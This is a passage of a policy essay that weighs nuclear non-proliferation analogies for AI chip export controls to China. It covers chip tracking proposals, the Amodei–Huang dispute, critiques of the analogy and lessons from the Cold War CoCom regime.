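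Among the controlled tools, James finds Chinese companies much stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography, where the restrictions are tightest. A simple version of the substitution argument predicts the opposite, although lithography is also the hardest to copy. A better test would follow each type of tool from 2014 and check whether Chinese sales rose above their earlier trend after a control began, allowing for stockpiling. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that each toolmaker it studied more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. That fits the rush to import tools before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023.

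The controls will probably lead China to make its own chipmaking tools sooner, but they have left it with worse chips in the meantime. So far they seem to have hurt China much more than they have helped it. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers become good enough to supply other countries.

### Durability compared with the centrifuge

Pakistan enriched enough uranium for bombs with a copy of a centrifuge that Urenco had abandoned. Later centrifuges are faster and cheaper to run, but the old design can still produce uranium for a bomb. Once a country has a working design, it no longer needs to keep up with the leading suppliers.

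Chip controls can keep China behind even if Chinese engineers eventually copy every machine that ASML sells today, because foreign chips and tools keep improving. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 until late 2028, four years after the B200 came out. By then Nvidia should be selling a chip two generations newer. Smuggled and stockpiled chips also lose much of their value within a few years.

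Chip controls have a weakness, because they work only while the leading companies keep improving. If the best chips double in speed every two years, a follower four years behind has chips a quarter as fast. If progress slows to a doubling every four years, the same lag leaves the follower with chips half as fast, even though the controls haven't changed. Nuclear controls can remain useful even if suppliers stop inventing better centrifuges.

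Chipmaking may also come to depend less on the controlled machine, as uranium enrichment did when centrifuges replaced diffusion plants. Huawei hopes for a similar change from a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of circuits so that SMIC doesn't have to print finer ones. Most of the machines used for stacking aren't under export controls. Huawei plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits two years earlier. LogicFolding would make China less dependent on EUV, but it probably wouldn't put Huawei ahead of Nvidia.

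An old chip remains useful for a task of fixed difficulty, such as helping to design a particular weapon, much as an old centrifuge can still enrich uranium. Better algorithms may even reduce the computing power the task requires. Export controls can delay China in gaining such an ability, but not for as long as they can keep it behind the most advanced models.

The Dutch have withheld EUV machines from China since 2019. If China starts making them on a commercial scale in the late 2030s, that control will have lasted almost twenty years, about as long as Iran needed to go from its first centrifuge blueprints to a complete cascade. No later invention could make Iran's cascade obsolete as a way to produce weapons material, but a Chinese machine that matched ASML's first production models would let SMIC make chips like those TSMC made in about 2019.

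## Whether AI chips should be treated like enriched uranium

Countries trade enriched uranium every year. The buyer accepts safeguards, the seller usually keeps the enrichment technology to itself, and most of the uranium fuels power stations. If governments treated AI chips the same way, they would allow sales on conditions and then check where the chips went. Some people who compare chips with nuclear technology want this. Others want to stop selling advanced chips to China altogether, which is closer to how governments treat nuclear weapons.

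*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ a lot, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is a fair defence of the research, but copying a nuclear rule is harder because a government also needs the conditions that made the rule work.

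### Tracking chips to keep them from rogue actors

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Hatz summarises the three parts of their strategy. Great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, in order to deter such attempts. The United States would strengthen its own AI industry. Governments would also keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" by securing chips and model weights and building technical barriers to misuse.

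The uranium comparison comes from the part of the paper about rogue actors and is not aimed mainly at China. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that this part "is not about restricting access to other superpowers", and that the United States might even want to coordinate with China on it. But he and his co-authors also want to strengthen the existing export controls, which mostly restrict China, and it would be awkward to ask China to help guard chips it isn't allowed to buy.

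### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the October 2022 chip controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield proposes turning them into a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check whether countries complied.

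If the United Arab Emirates joined, its government would have to regulate the training of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give notice before a very large training run, assess its risks, protect the weights from theft and let outsiders test the model. The government would also track its advanced chips and refuse to export large numbers of them to countries the agency had not found compliant. In return, Emirati companies could buy the newest chips in large quantities, and the country would share in the research and other benefits the agency promoted. If the country broke the rules, the other members would stop selling it chips until it complied.

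Belfield proposes four stages:

1. Chipmakers and sellers give each advanced chip a unique identity and report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Members require security features in the chips, such as location checks or limits on linking them into large clusters.
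4. Members withhold the chips from countries that stay outside.

Belfield expects supplier countries to join because they would not want a "compute haven", a country with looser rules, to undercut their own regulation. Buyers would join to keep their access to chips. They could not stockpile them and then leave, because chips soon go out of date.

The agreement would give buyers something in return for accepting conditions, which the American controls do not. It would also be more equal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because American developers would face the same rules as everyone else, whereas the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept little inspection.

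Some of the conditions Belfield relied on have changed. His first steps built on a Biden executive order that made developers report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Belfield also thought diversion was small, but later estimates suggest smugglers have moved several hundred thousand chips. The AI Diffusion Rule offered other countries a similar trade of chips for security, and the United States dropped it within four months. Buyers would probably want a treaty before trusting such an offer again.

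Belfield expects that the agency would start without China, citing the general hostility between the American and Chinese governments, China's objections to the existing controls and American fears of espionage. He points out that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access by proving that it met the standards. But China seems unlikely to accept having to prove this to inspectors from an agency made up of American allies.

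### Amodei's remark and Nvidia's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much blunter comparison in January 2026, as the United States was preparing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. At Davos, he called the idea "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Later that month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejected the argument that America wins by spreading its technology, comparing it to arming North Korea and then "bragging that the missile casings are made by Boeing".

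Amodei's argument rests on his belief that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, not on chips being weapons. He believes China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and thinks those years will probably include the "critical period" in which somebody builds what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expects such AI within a year or two. Each generation of AI could then help build the next, so whoever is ahead might gain a permanent lead.

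Evidence on China's chip production supports the claim that China is years behind. Most of the argument depends on the claim about a critical period, which is a forecast. If Amodei is right, the controls only have to work for a few years, but a few years' delay matters much less if AI keeps improving without giving anyone a decisive lead.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied in April on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel slightly garbled the remark, saying that Boeing had bragged, and Huang answered that comparing AI to any of this was "lunacy". When Patel then suggested that computing power was like enriched uranium, Huang called the analogy "lousy" and "illogical". Huang returned to the subject in a Stanford class, where, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), and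 that he recommends them to his family but atomic bombs to nobody.

Huang is right that a chip is not much like a bomb, since a single chip is harmless and most buyers have civilian uses for it. But this doesn't answer the uranium comparison. Reactor fuel is also an ordinary commercial product, and governments put it under safeguards because a large quantity could be used to make a bomb. Patel weakened his own case by saying that countries don't want to send enriched uranium abroad, when in fact they do export it under certain conditions.

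Huang's more serious argument to Patel was that China already has enough computing power for the uses that worry Americans. He thinks China has enough electricity to make up for slower chips by linking more of them together. But electricity doesn't solve the memory shortage, and Huawei's chips this year have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huang may still be right about particular abilities, since better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given task needs. Patel replied that quantity would matter even then, because a model that can break into computers is more dangerous when its owner can run a million copies instead of a thousand.

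Neither man is a neutral judge. Nvidia profits from selling the chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

### Whether the differences defeat the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) attack the analogy most directly in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no AI input is as easy to withhold as fissile material, and that AI's strategic value rises gradually.

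Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so governments can restrict nuclear technology without disturbing most of the economy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and even armed forces will mostly use it for things other than weapons. Belfield's partial answer is that the chips he wants to control are less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a control could leave phones and cars alone. But those few chips run many of the AI services that businesses use. Denying them to a whole country therefore harms its civilian economy much more than denying it centrifuges, which is a reason to attach conditions to sales rather than ban them.

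Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the related objection in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no line between civil and military use. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel and promise not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. But an AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is not perfectly sharp, since reprocessing can also serve a peaceful purpose. Japan, for example, built its Rokkasho plant to recycle reactor fuel. Still, nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector who finds an H200 in the right data centre can't tell from the chip whether its user is designing drugs or weapons. Chip controls therefore have to sort buyers by who they are or how much computing power they want, and neither reliably predicts how they will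 use it.

Klyman and Piliero accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input and that governments could use them to limit who builds the best models. They doubt that anyone can contain a model once it exists, so they would rather limit how states behave. For example, they cite an American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea that required each side to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. The United States and China could similarly notify each other before large training runs. This is sensible, but each government would find the other's notices easier to believe if someone also counted the chips.

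Horowitz and Kahn's weakest objection, at least for now, is that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, because smuggled chips are spreading and Chinese companies can eventually learn to make their own. But uranium is common, and only the ability to enrich it is scarce. Pakistan and North Korea both acquired that ability. China has spent far more on chips than either of them spent on centrifuges and still can't make the best chips.

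Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. He cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, compared with one to three companies for many steps in making AI chips. This comparison overstates the difference, because the nuclear list includes machine tools with ordinary industrial uses, while he picked the steps in chip production with the fewest companies. A comparison with commercial enrichment, where four operators have nearly all the capacity, would show a smaller difference.

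Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing about trained models, which are software that anyone can copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip controls cannot retrieve them.

Their last objection is that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude bomb transforms its position, whereas AI becomes more valuable as it improves. They accept that superintelligence might one day give its owner a lasting advantage, but regard this as unproven. The difference is real, but it also helps the case for chip controls. Nuclear controls have failed if 25 kilograms of uranium-235 reach a country that wants a bomb, but if 100,000 chips reach China, it gains computing power and still has much less than the United States. Leaky chip controls can therefore preserve a lead, though they are much less useful for denying China a particular ability.

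Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and ask what governments will do with it. Amodei also wants to gain only a few years. They disagree with him mainly over whether those years will be decisive.

### CoCom and its three lessons

CoCom, a Cold War committee, may be a better precedent for chip controls, because it also tried to slow down a rival great power. From 1949, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods not to sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom had no founding treaty, and members could ask for exceptions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three discouraging lessons from it.

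Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson is that the list of controlled technologies grows. It starts with a few military technologies, but the civilian economy supports the army, so almost anything can seem worth controlling. Governments also add items to punish bad behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. In the 1980s, the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reasons to stop cooperating.

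The chip controls grew from 2022 to 2024, as this lesson suggests they would. But CoCom also loosened its controls at times. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One exception let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. The H200 licences, which came during a trade truce, look more like these exceptions than like part of a steady expansion of controls.

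The second lesson is that controlled goods get through and the target country adapts. In the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were trying to steal foreign technology. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that the Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. They say it was the only evasion that brought a strong American response.

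Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its planned economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. They expect controls to hold China back less because Chinese companies are much better at using the technology they obtain.

Some of their own evidence suggests the opposite. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The department wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to exaggerate the loss. But if the figure is even roughly right, the Soviet Union could use what it stole, and stopping more of the theft would have preserved several years of that lead. Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Galeev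 and Sastry say that CoCom worked, but they offer little proof and spend most of their article on its failures.

AI chips are also harder to steal in useful amounts than milling machines. A Soviet shipyard needed only a few milling machines and could use them for years, while a Chinese developer training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips and has to replace them regularly. Lind and Mastanduno treat DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls are failing, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that American rules had allowed into China.

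The third lesson, that controls divide allies, has held up best. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The Soviet bloc then accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. The Dutch have reacted to the MATCH Act much as European governments reacted to the pipeline sanctions.

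Lind and Mastanduno oppose proposals for a new CoCom, which they fear would force allies to choose openly between the United States and China. Galeev and Sastry instead conclude that the United States should build stronger multilateral institutions and a way to track chips. Governments might not have to choose between these views. CoCom was informal and kept quiet because some members didn't want to advertise the embargo, but its decisions still applied to every member at once, unlike the American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools.

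### A different precedent for each aim

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there has been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". Writers on both sides of the nuclear analogy also want the controls to do different things, so they often fail to address each other's arguments.

| Aim | Closest precedent | What success would look like |
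| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny technology to a rival great power | CoCom | The rival stays years behind |
| Keep dangerous abilities from small states and terrorists | Nuclear supplier controls and safeguards | Very few new actors get them |
| Agree on limits that also bind China | The NPT | Both powers accept checks and neither breaks out |

Amodei wants to deny chips to the Chinese government, and CoCom is the precedent for that. The NPT is a poor precedent because it recognised the Soviet Union and China as nuclear-weapon states and never tried to take their weapons away. A policy of denial can tolerate some smuggling as long as China stays behind, but its supporters have to keep the support of allies, most of which trade heavily with China.

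Hendrycks's aim of stopping rogue actors is much closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's aim, and rivals have a reason to cooperate on it. In the 1960s, US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union then formed a "tacit partnership" to limit the weapons' spread, which led to the NPT. China might similarly prefer that terrorists and unstable neighbours not have AI that can design a pathogen.

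Chip controls are the wrong safeguard against terrorists, however, because a terrorist group would download a model rather than train its own. The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so chip controls do little to stop misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on resilience, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly recommends using "adaptation buffers", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. These are good arguments against relying on chip controls to stop terrorists, but they apply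 much less to a rival state, which needs chips in bulk to train leading models and run them at scale.

The NPT is the model for a treaty that includes China, but the earlier Baruch Plan shows how such a proposal can fail. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

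Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement resembles the NPT in its terms, but with its likely first members it would work more like CoCom, with a group of American allies deciding what China may buy. To make the agreement acceptable to China, the United States would have to open its own data centres to inspection and offer China advanced chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. It could not make that offer while also trying to keep those chips out of China, so it would first have to choose between them.
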